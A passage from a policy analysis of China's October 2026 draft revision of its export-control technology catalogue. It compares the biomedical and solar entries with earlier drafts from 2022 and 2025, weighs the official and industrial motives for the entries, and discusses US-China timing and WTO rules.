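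China also does not clearly lead in the technologies behind these platforms. Shao told 第一财经 that Chinese companies are strong in turning cell therapies and nucleic acid drugs into treatments for patients. He thinks they are still catching up with the world's leaders, or are level with them, in original tools such as new gene-editing enzymes and new vectors. If the principle were to guard only the newest generation of technology, the entry should be narrower, covering only the parts of a platform where China is ahead.

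### Room for bargaining

A more sceptical view is that the ministries want discretion and will decide most cases by negotiation. Much of the wording would allow this. The authorities would judge each restricted export separately under broad criteria, and the "other facilitating measures" on offer could cover many things. MOFCOM can add new cases to the registration duty by notice. For AI, the spokesperson promised further help with exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. The treatment of a technology would then depend partly on who receives it.

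The catalogue's general principles do little to limit this discretion. In the translation by the Japanese trade-control organisation CISTEC (2026), the main grounds for restricting a technology are the same as those for banning one. The principles contain no rule for choosing between the two classes and no reference to platforms, products or ownership.

Such uncertainty discourages deals. Investment firms and banks say that proposed American and Chinese restrictions have stalled a boom in biotech deals, according to AsiaOne's *Proposed US curbs force rethink of China biotech deals* (2026). The American proposal would affect many more drug companies, so it probably accounts for most of the slowdown.

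Yet the ministries do not appear to have wanted as much discretion as possible. The draft includes a capacity threshold, so an engineer can design a slightly smaller polysilicon plant and export it freely. It leaves platform licences outside the controls, so officials cannot grant or refuse them. It also uses bans, which give officials less discretion than restrictions because they can approve a restricted export in return for something but must change the catalogue to permit a prohibited one.

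The ministries consulted the main companies before publishing the draft, and bargaining at that stage may explain the contrast between the sectors better than any general principle does. Drug developers depend on licensing for much of their foreign income and would have had good reason to ask for an exemption. The largest solar manufacturers mostly sell panels, and some would gain if foreign competitors could not buy the best equipment. Chen Gang of the cell maker Aiko told China Daily that the controls would move competition "from price to quality and value". This explanation is an inference, because the ministries have not published the companies' submissions.

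The final wording could make the rules for the two sectors more alike. If the ministries exempted solar factories that Chinese companies own abroad, ownership would matter in both sectors. If they limited the biomedical exemption to licences for single drugs, as Kang expects, the drug platforms would have to stay in China, and the platform-and-product description would then fit them.

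## How have earlier drafts of the catalogue changed before adoption?

Earlier drafts suggest that the ministries will adopt most of the October 2026 proposals but may narrow some. The ministries made major changes to the December 2022 draft, dropping its solar entry and narrowing its broad ban on human gene editing. They kept all the main proposals in the January 2025 draft, which brought battery technology into the catalogue.

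| Draft published | Final text published | Time between | New entries proposed | New entries adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2022 | 21 December 2023 | 356 days (11.7 months) | 7 | 4 |
| 2 January 2025 | 15 July 2025 | 194 days (6.4 months) | 1 | 1 |
| 16 October 2026 | Not yet | 50 days by 5 December 2026 | 40 | Not yet known |

The ministries would adopt the current draft at the end of April 2027 if they move as quickly as they did in 2025, or in early October if they take as long as they did in 2023. The slower pace may be the better guide, because the 2025 revision affected only five entries, while the 2022 draft affected 75.

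Five of the eight new entries in two earlier drafts were adopted. At the same rate, 10 or 11 of the 17 biomedical and solar entries would be adopted. This estimate is unreliable because two drafts are a very small sample, seven of the eight entries came from a single draft, and the ministries had different aims then.

### The catalogue from 2001 to 2020

The ministries issued the first catalogue in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025, according to the ministry statement that Geopolitechs translated. Twelve years passed between the first two revisions, but only 19 months between the last two.

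The ministries adopted the 2020 revision on 28 August that year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export 2022*. Its biomedical additions were narrower than their names suggest. The restriction on gene manipulation, for example, is in the agricultural part, beside newly discovered plant genes for yield and disease resistance. Tony Chen, a partner at the law firm Jones Day, told BioCentury it was unclear whether the restriction also applied outside agriculture. If it did, he said, it could cover CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place.

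Chen thought a new restriction on genetically modified cell lines for manufacturing could apply to cells that produce vaccines or antibodies. Katherine Wang of the law firm Ropes & Gray expected minimal impact, because China did not necessarily lead in the technologies involved.

The catalogue's codes suggest that the ministries may work on an entry long before the public sees it. Under the format rules in MOFCOM's consultation notice of December 2022, the first two digits of a code give the year in which the ministries revised the catalogue. But the code of the drone entry, which they added in 2020, begins with 18, so they had probably written the entry in 2018. The code of the solar entry in the December 2022 draft begins with 21, so that entry was probably more than a year old when companies first read it.

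### The solar entry that disappeared

In 2022 the ministries mainly wanted to shorten the catalogue, proposing to delete 32 entries, amend 36 and add 7, which would have reduced the total from 164 to 139. In the notice, they presented this as a way to encourage international technical cooperation. In its summary, *China Proposed Changes to the “Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted”* (2023), the law firm Mayer Brown observed that the draft would also tighten controls where China might have a technological advantage.

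One of the seven new entries would have restricted the technology for making solar wafers. It listed three examples:

- large wafers;
- black silicon, whose finely textured surface reflects very little light;
- highly efficient processes for casting silicon in blocks, a cheaper alternative to pulling a single crystal.

The entry had no numerical threshold and ended its list with "and the like", so officials could have applied it to almost any advanced wafer process. Gabby Chen, writing for the technology news site JW Insights in January 2023, said the additions would help China keep its dominance in solar manufacturing.

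The ministries left the entry out of the final text. The fullest explanation is in *因时而变* (2023), by the Chinese law firm Han Kun. Many solar companies were planning factories abroad, and they reacted strongly to the draft and made many suggestions to the commerce authorities. Han Kun presents the deletion as a response to these objections.

According to Han Kun, MOFCOM gave a more general explanation. An official called the revision a routine adjustment to changes in technology and gave no separate reason for dropping the solar entry. The claim that the companies' objections caused the deletion is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one.

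There may have been other reasons. Hogan Lovells' *China updates technology catalogue for export control, targeting emerging and cutting-edge sectors* says that MOFCOM withdrew some restrictions that were too broad or generic, and that the revision largely ended controls on outdated or widely used technologies. The solar entry covered both kinds of technology, since by 2023 large wafers were standard in the industry and manufacturers were abandoning cast silicon for pulled crystals.

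Large wafers are back in the October 2026 draft after a 34-month reprieve, in the restricted entry for ultra-thin, large wafers. Black silicon and casting are not on the published list of entries. Companies can't assume that a technology left out of the next revision will stay unrestricted.

### How the gene-editing ban became narrower

The 2022 draft would have banned the export of cell cloning and gene editing technology for use in humans. Its control points named CRISPR and two older editing tools, along with general techniques such as switching off a gene or inserting a new one. Together, these tools and techniques covered most of the methods companies use to develop gene-edited treatments.

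The draft also contained a separate *restricted* entry for CRISPR, which covered research that could cause serious harm and the editing of embryos, eggs and sperm. The two entries made little sense together, because a company could have applied for a licence to export CRISPR technology for the most controversial uses but not for ordinary medical ones.

Companies objected to the broad ban. Lu, Zhang and Gao warned in *China on the Move in Life Sciences* that it would heavily affect Chinese drug companies that license products to foreign partners or plan laboratories and factories abroad. They added that foreign companies might hesitate to license technology into China. According to Han Kun, people in the industry argued that gene editing in China still depended heavily on international cooperation. Some companies proposed limiting the entry to germ cells, meaning eggs, sperm and embryonic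 cells.

CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates the final text of December 2023. In that text, the export ban covers gene editing of human germ cells that is ethically controversial and can cause great harm. The entry's title still mentions cell cloning, but its control point does not. The ministries seem to have moved the wording of the restricted CRISPR entry into the ban and deleted the rest. They also dropped a proposed restriction on synthetic biology, which would have covered methods of assembling DNA and of engineering cells to produce chemicals.

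Under its final wording, the 2023 ban should not affect gene-edited CAR-T therapies or the edited blood stem cells that companies use to treat thalassaemia, because neither T cells nor blood stem cells are germ cells. This matters for the October 2026 draft because the ban's title alone suggests that it could stop a company from licensing out a gene-edited CAR-T platform.

### Which other proposals changed?

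The ministries kept a new restriction on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and helps some cars detect obstacles, but narrowed it until it no longer affected the companies that had worried about it. The draft covered all lidar technology for vehicles. The final entry applies only if a system meets one of several conditions, such as a range of more than 2 kilometres or an accuracy finer than 2 millimetres. The AT128, a widely used car lidar from the Chinese company Hesai, has a range of 210 metres and an accuracy of 3 centimetres. According to an article that Han Kun cites, the industry believed that no car lidar then on the market met any of the conditions.

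Thresholds already in the draft could also change. For a technology that inspects the contents of internet traffic, the ministries raised the minimum speed from 10 to 500 gigabits per second. A similar increase in a solar entry's threshold would set it higher than any existing factory can reach.

The ministries also deleted two older restrictions that the draft would have kept, including one on medical diagnostic equipment such as the magnets in MRI scanners. These deletions and the three dropped proposals reduced the catalogue from the planned 139 entries to 134.

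But the ministries kept the ban on rare-earth technology, which has the same four control points in the 2022 draft and in CSET's translation of the final text. It covers rare-earth separation and magnet production, among other things. China dominates this industry, and its rare-earth companies were presumably less eager than solar manufacturers to build factories abroad. If that explains the difference, the ministries relaxed controls that would have hurt Chinese exporters and kept those that mainly hurt foreigners.

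### The battery precedent

The January 2025 draft had far fewer proposals. The ministries proposed to control technologies for making battery cathodes and for extracting lithium and gallium, and to remove the ban on exporting traditional Chinese building techniques. The final text of July 2025 included all of these changes, according to Geopolitechs. The cathode technologies became a new restricted entry. The ministries added five control points on lithium to an existing entry on metals and rewrote its gallium control point. They also removed two restrictions on building technology.

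The ministries had again consulted industry associations, experts and the public, but this time they didn't drop any subject from the draft, whereas in 2023 they had dropped solar wafers. The comments may have led to changes in thresholds or wording, which Geopolitechs' account doesn't show because it describes the draft only by subject.

The 2025 revision, which added controls on battery cathode technology, is the closest precedent for the solar entries in the October 2026 draft. In both cases, the ministries proposed to control a manufacturing technology in which Chinese companies led the world, and justified the controls by its growing use in sensitive fields. CSET read the 2025 revision as a sign of China's confidence in its lead in these battery technologies. The ministries kept the battery controls even though battery makers were building factories abroad, as solar companies had been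 when the ministries dropped the proposed wafer controls in 2023. The ministries may have become stricter since then, or they may have kept the cathode entry because it was much narrower than the wafer entry.

### How have the controls worked since?

There is little evidence of how officials have applied either control. There are no gene editing licences to count because the technology is prohibited. The ban has probably affected few commercial deals, since Chinese criminal law already forbids implanting edited human embryos and companies develop their treatments with other cells.

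The battery entry would be more informative, because exporters can apply for a licence, but Geopolitechs and CSET describe only what the ministries adopted. They don't report how officials have since decided applications or whether any project has had to wait. The solar industry association's assurance that officials usually approve ordinary applications has therefore not been tested against the closest precedent. If officials had approved most battery applications within the official 45 working days, solar equipment makers could expect much the same. If they had refused projects in some countries, a supplier with an Indian customer would have reason to worry.

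### What is different in 2026?

In 2022 MOFCOM asked only for comments, and companies could keep exporting the technologies in the draft without telling anyone in advance. Geopolitechs mentions no interim requirement in 2025 either. The requirement to register exports before the ministries adopt the controls therefore appears to be new.

The Ministry of Commerce announcement makes it more likely that some revised catalogue will be adopted. Under the announcement, the duty ends only when the revised catalogue takes effect, so the ministries evidently expect to finish the revision. If they abandoned the revision, they would have to end the duty by a separate decision.

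Registration is less useful for predicting what will happen to any single entry, and it could even lead to changes, because it shows the ministries which exports each entry would affect. If hundreds of ordinary drug licences were registered under the platform entries, the ministries would have good reason to define "platform" more narrowly. In 2023 they had to rely more on what companies volunteered.

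The 2026 proposal also has more official weight. MOFCOM's trade-in-services department issued the 2022 notice in its own name, whereas the October 2026 text is a joint announcement that the Bureau of Security and Control handled. A security office may be less willing than a trade office to drop a control because exporters object.

The ministries have also already dealt with some of the complaints that changed the 2022 draft. The spokesperson described early consultation, thresholds and licensing exemptions in 央视新闻, whereas the 2022 draft had no exceptions for particular kinds of deal. The companies that would otherwise have objected most strongly may already have most of what they wanted.

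For these reasons, the ministries seem unlikely to drop the solar entries altogether, as they did in 2023. Changes like those to the lidar and gene-editing entries seem more plausible. For example, the ministries could raise an efficiency threshold for solar cells, or limit the pathogen ban to work that makes a microbe more dangerous, which would reassure vaccine developers. The broadest entries are the most open to such changes, especially the two drug-platform bans, which have no known threshold.

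## Why did China choose these technologies now?

The official reason for the solar entries is the growing use of solar cells in spaceflight and defence, but this clearly fits only three of the twelve. The wish to protect an industrial lead fits more of them. In biomedicine, biosecurity explains the pathogen ban, while the bans on drug platforms look like an attempt to keep foreign companies from buying promising technology early. Talks with Washington may have affected the publication date, but they probably did not determine the choice of solar technologies, because in April officials were already consulting manufacturers about controls.

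### The official reasons

In answers published by 央视新闻, MOFCOM's spokesperson gave one general reason for all 40 technologies. The spokesperson said that AI, biomedical and solar technologies have more and more uses in sensitive fields, that all the major economies control such exports to some extent, and that China has to keep the technologies from getting out of control or spreading improperly. The spokesperson also called the revision routine and denied that it targets any country. It is fair to call the procedure routine, apart from the interim registration, since this would be the fourth revision in about six years.

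The more specific reasons were biosecurity for the pathogen ban and, for the solar controls, the sensitive uses of solar cells in areas such as spaceflight, defence and high-security infrastructure. Xinhua's report of the same answers omits both reasons, although it keeps the security reason for AI and mentions that the solar controls are narrow.

### Why satellites need light, efficient cells

Efficient cells allow a satellite to use smaller solar wings, which weigh less and so cost less to launch. Smaller wings are also easier to fold into a rocket and meet less drag from the thin air in low orbit.

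A satellite that needs 20 kilowatts would need about 72 square metres of cells that just reach the draft's 20.5% efficiency threshold for use in space, or 49 square metres of 30% efficient cells. The silicon in 72 square metres weighs about 23 kilograms if the wafers are 140 micrometres thick, and half that at 70 micrometres. The cover glass, wiring and frame usually weigh more than the silicon, but thin cells can bend, so engineers can also use a lighter frame.

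For decades most satellites have used gallium arsenide cells, which are efficient and resist radiation well but cost too much for fleets of thousands of satellites. Silicon cells are a cheaper alternative. Perovskite tandem cells could become a lighter and more efficient one, but they would have to work for years in orbit. A flexible tandem cell developed at LONGi reached a certified efficiency of 33.6% and lasted more than 2,000 hours (about three months) under continuous light, according to TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets*.

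### Does spaceflight explain all twelve entries?

| Fit with the official reason | Solar entries |
|---|---|
| Clear | Wafers of 70 micrometres or less; heterojunction cells; perovskite and tandem cells and modules |
| Partial | Ultra-thin, large wafers; high-efficiency TOPCon and back-contact cells |
| Weak | All four polysilicon entries; pulling and machining silicon rods; edge passivation |

Back-contact cells have powered experimental solar aircraft, but the draft lists them in the same entry as TOPCon cells, which manufacturers make almost entirely for use on the ground. The same furnace can produce polysilicon for both satellite cells and roof panels.

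The scale of SpaceX's plans gives only limited support to the official reason, because the draft leaves polysilicon free to export and SpaceX could buy it from China without the technology to make it. At the draft's efficiency threshold and today's wafer thickness, the 100 gigawatts of cells that SpaceX plans to make would take roughly 160,000 tonnes of polysilicon, the output of more than five lines of the size the draft would restrict.

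The same gap weakens the argument even for the three entries that fit. A foreign army could buy finished Chinese cells for its satellites, unless the dual-use list covers them. If the ministries were mainly worried about military use, that list would also be the obvious place for these entries, as the announcement of the 2023 catalogue acknowledged. But the boundary between the catalogue and the dual-use list has become less strict. According to CISTEC, the catalogue originally covered ordinary technologies unrelated to security, and the ministries added many security-related ones from 2020.

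"National security" can also have a broader meaning. Yan Dazhou, chief scientist for advanced materials at the state-owned company China Minmetals, told The Paper that the controls protect China's energy and economic security (东方财富网). All twelve entries fit that definition, but so would almost any technology in which China leads. The satellites would also add little to the national security case under that definition.

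### Protecting an industrial lead

The thresholds are the best evidence for an industrial motive, because those for polysilicon match the largest Chinese plants. The brokers whose research 中财网 summarises think China mainly wants to delay the point at which its advanced factories can be copied cheaply abroad, especially in the United States and India. Analysts cited in the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne also think China wants to preserve its dominance while India builds up its own industry.

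Chinese supporters of the controls say much the same, though they present it as self-defence. Jia Rui, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, complained that some countries keep out Chinese panels with tariffs while attracting Chinese companies and engineers to build factories there. He wanted exports of mature technology to continue and the state to review other technology according to how advanced, strategically valuable and commercially sensitive it is. The draft's classes are close to what he proposed.

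This motive explains the biomedical entries less well, because China does not clearly lead in drug platforms. Without a clear lead, China has more to lose if other countries follow its example and deny Chinese buyers access to their own platforms.

### Keeping foreign buyers from picking off new technology

Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that the revision can keep certain cutting-edge technologies from being "cherry-picked". The draft's biomedicine rules support his view. A foreign company could still pay to use a platform but could not own it, as one would expect if China were worried about buyouts like AstraZeneca's purchase of Gracell.

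Such buyouts are rare, which weakens this explanation. The ministries may have acted early, since Chinese platforms have only recently become good enough to attract large offers and a ban cannot undo a completed sale. The solar entries need another explanation, because critics usually complain that Chinese solar companies sell too much. The Paper reports that critics accuse some suppliers of giving foreign competitors a cheap "blood transfusion" for short-term income.

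### Restraining Chinese solar companies

China's solar factories can make far more than they can sell at a profit, so manufacturers and equipment suppliers can look for better margins abroad, even if a new factory there later competes with those in China. Jia accused some companies of lacking a sense of the national interest and transferring core processes for temporary gain.

Other policies fit this explanation. CITIC Securities reads the export draft and the industry ministry's proposed factory standards as one policy, in which the draft would slow new capacity abroad and the standards would push weak capacity at home to close. The finance ministry and the tax administration also abolished the export rebate of value-added tax on solar products from 1 April 2026. This made exporting panels from China less profitable and gives manufacturers another reason to produce abroad, which the draft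 would make harder for the newest technology.

However, the draft would still let companies move ordinary module assembly and older cell lines abroad, so it would restrain only some of the companies that expand overseas.

### The list of 63 technologies

In March 2026, researchers from several Chinese state institutes proposed a method for choosing which technologies to control and used it to list 63. The study became widely known in June, after the South China Morning Post reported on it. That report appears in the Malaysian newspaper The Star as *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies*.

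The researchers began with patents and existing Chinese and foreign technology lists. In advanced materials, for example, they used machine learning to group more than 215,000 international patent records and network analysis to find the technologies that connect many others. Experts from research institutes, industry and government-linked bodies then reviewed the candidates over several rounds. The first author, Peng Xianke of the Chinese Academy of Engineering Innovation Strategy, said the final list came from both the patents and the experts' judgement.

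The full method has three tests, which the consultancy Trivium China explains in *China is rethinking its industrial technology export controls*:

- **Necessity:** the technology matters strategically to China, and China leads the world in it.
- **Feasibility:** the technology is mature enough to control, and buyers cannot easily get it elsewhere.
- **Impact:** a restriction would not cost China more in innovation, jobs and trade than it costs China's rivals.

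The researchers sorted the 63 technologies into "urgent" candidates for control, "forward-looking" ones to watch and "reserve" ones not ready for controls. They lacked the time and data to assess whether buyers had other sources or what a restriction would cost. The list therefore mainly shows where the researchers thought China was strong.

The Star names perovskite solar cells among the 63 technologies. Record China's *Countering the U.S., Chinese Think Tank Publishes List of 63 Export-Controlled Technologies* (2026) puts "solar cell-related technologies" in the top tier, and this may be the same item. The study anticipated, in general terms, the October ban on perovskite technology. It also covered medicine, but neither article names a biomedical technology, and together they name only about 13 of the 63. Polysilicon, thin wafers or cell therapy could be among the roughly 50 others.

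The untested parts of the method would have made a difference. Cold hydrogenation for polysilicon would probably pass all three tests. Perovskite tandems might fail the second test, because nobody mass-produces them yet and Oxford PV offers an alternative. An siRNA platform would have difficulty passing the first, which requires China to lead the world in the technology. If the ministries used this method, they did not apply it strictly.

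It is not known whether they used the study at all. Peng called it an academic exploration and said the government had not adopted it as a basis for export restrictions. Trivium China expects the study to inform debate at the highest levels, arguing that such research does not appear in China unless the leadership wants options. That argument seems too strong, since Chinese academics publish many proposals that the government never adopts.

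Some of the draft's features also resemble earlier proposals. In 2023 the legal scholars Chen Zhe, Chen Jiabei and Zhang Ziyuan urged China to create licence exceptions, update its list continuously and link technology controls with the screening of foreign investment. The October draft includes concessions for certain licences and provides for regular updates, and a foreign takeover already triggers interim registration.

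### Retaliation, or leverage over Washington?

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Chinese officials consult solar manufacturers about export controls |
| 2 June | Members of the US House introduce a bill to review some biotech licences |
| 5 August | China announces countermeasures against the United States |
| 24 September | Trump and Xi meet in Washington |
| 16 October | The ministries publish the draft catalogue |
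| 22 October | The US Treasury proposes limits on investment in Chinese biotech |
| 15 November | The comment period closes |
| 16 November | The US Commerce Department announces new chip export controls |
| 17 November | Trump is due in Shenzhen, where he is to meet Xi again |

China's draft cannot have been a response to the Treasury's proposal or the November chip rules, because both came later. The Treasury is also unlikely to have written a long biotech rule in response to the draft in only six days. But each government could see what the other was preparing, and the United States had been restricting chip exports to China since 2022. The Chinese ministries may have had the general direction of American policy in mind without responding to any one measure.

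In August, China openly retaliated against American measures that included import bans on foreign drones, routers and power inverters, and the addition of 43 Chinese companies to a forced-labour list. China's commerce ministry said the measures violated an understanding between the two countries' leaders and left China no choice but to respond, according to CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026). China tightened controls on exports of drone-related dual-use items to the United States and put seven American companies on a countermeasures list. The October draft names no American measure and applies to every country, so if it was retaliation, it was indirect.

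The case that China wanted leverage is somewhat better. Comments on the draft had just closed when the Shenzhen meeting took place, so the ministries could still soften it without repealing anything. The heterojunction entry affects equipment that Tesla and SpaceX may want. *China's message to its rivals* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Business Times, sums up the message of China's controls, including those on solar processes, as "You need what we make".

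Washington also acted shortly before meetings. In July, *Will Donald Trump's China squeeze for summit leverage actually work?* (Yang, 2026) reported analysts' warnings that new American technology curbs and tariffs could harm the talks. According to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), the Commerce Department announced its chip rules the day before Trump was due in Shenzhen.

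Much of the draft, however, would give China little to bargain with. American drug companies mostly want licences, which would stay largely unrestricted, and the solar controls would hurt India at least as much as the United States. *Who holds the leverage?* (2026), written just before the September meeting, named rare earths and China's manufacturing base among Xi's strengths. The ministries had also begun work on the solar controls at least five months earlier. They could still have timed the publication for diplomatic effect, but the dates alone don't show whether they did. A relaxation of the heterojunction entry soon after a deal with Washington, or a Chinese official's account of the decision, would be better evidence.

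### How do other countries control technology?

Cui defends the draft by saying that the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain and South Korea all regularly manage technology exports. They do, and several have recently tightened their controls. In August 2026 the US government updated its list of critical and emerging technologies and new Japanese rules on machine-tool exports took effect, according to *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报【2026年第31期（总177期）】* (2026), a weekly bulletin from 深圳市商务发展促进中心, a trade promotion centre in Shenzhen.

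The comparison is weaker when it comes to the purpose of the controls. The EU's common list covers dual-use items, and officials would not normally refuse a licence because a foreign factory might compete with a European one. American controls also rest mainly on security and foreign policy, although the Chinese researchers who compiled the list of 63 argue that Washington has used them against rivals that threaten its technological dominance. South Korea is a closer match because it also controls commercially valuable know-how. Its law on industrial technology protects "national core technologies", including some for batteries and displays, and lets the government review both exports and foreign takeovers.

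Critics can fairly add that China once benefited from the openness it now wants to limit. Lü Jinbiao, the polysilicon specialist, told The Paper that Chinese companies brought in the Siemens process from abroad about twenty years ago, then raised the capacity of a line from the thousand-tonne scale to 30,000 tonnes. China also long required foreign carmakers to form joint ventures with local partners, much like the terms its solar industry now objects to in other countries. This history weakens the complaint about forced technology transfer, though it doesn't make the draft unlawful.

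### Do World Trade Organization rules allow the controls?

Cui also told Global Times that the catalogue conforms to international rules, but did not name any. According to CISTEC, China drew up the catalogue when it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, to keep certain technologies out of the opening of its trade. This origin does not guarantee that every later entry complies with WTO law.

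The WTO's agreement on goods, the GATT, generally forbids members to ban exports or restrict them through licences. This rule does not apply to most of the catalogue, which covers know-how rather than goods. The key solar equipment is the part of the draft most open to challenge because machines are goods. China lost WTO cases in 2012 over its export limits on raw materials and in 2014 over its limits on rare earths.

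China would probably rely on the GATT's exception for essential security interests, which covers, among other things, trade in goods that supply a military establishment and action in an emergency in international relations. In a 2019 case about Russian transit restrictions, a WTO panel held that it could examine whether such conditions exist. The exception might cover controls on equipment for making solar cells for satellites, but controls on polysilicon furnaces would be much harder to defend. China also rejects this argument when the United States makes it. In November 2026, its foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the definition of national security to justify the new chip controls.

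A complaint about the drug platforms would more likely rest on TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. TRIPS gives patent owners the right to assign and license their patents, but the draft would bar Chinese companies from assigning platform patents to foreign buyers. It is unclear whether a WTO panel would find that an export ban breaches that right, and TRIPS also has a security exception.

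Even a government with a good case might not get a binding ruling. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019, so the losing side can usually block a decision by appealing. China and the EU have agreed on a substitute procedure for appeals between them. The United States and India, whose solar plans the draft would affect most, have not joined it, so the EU is better placed than they are to bring a case.
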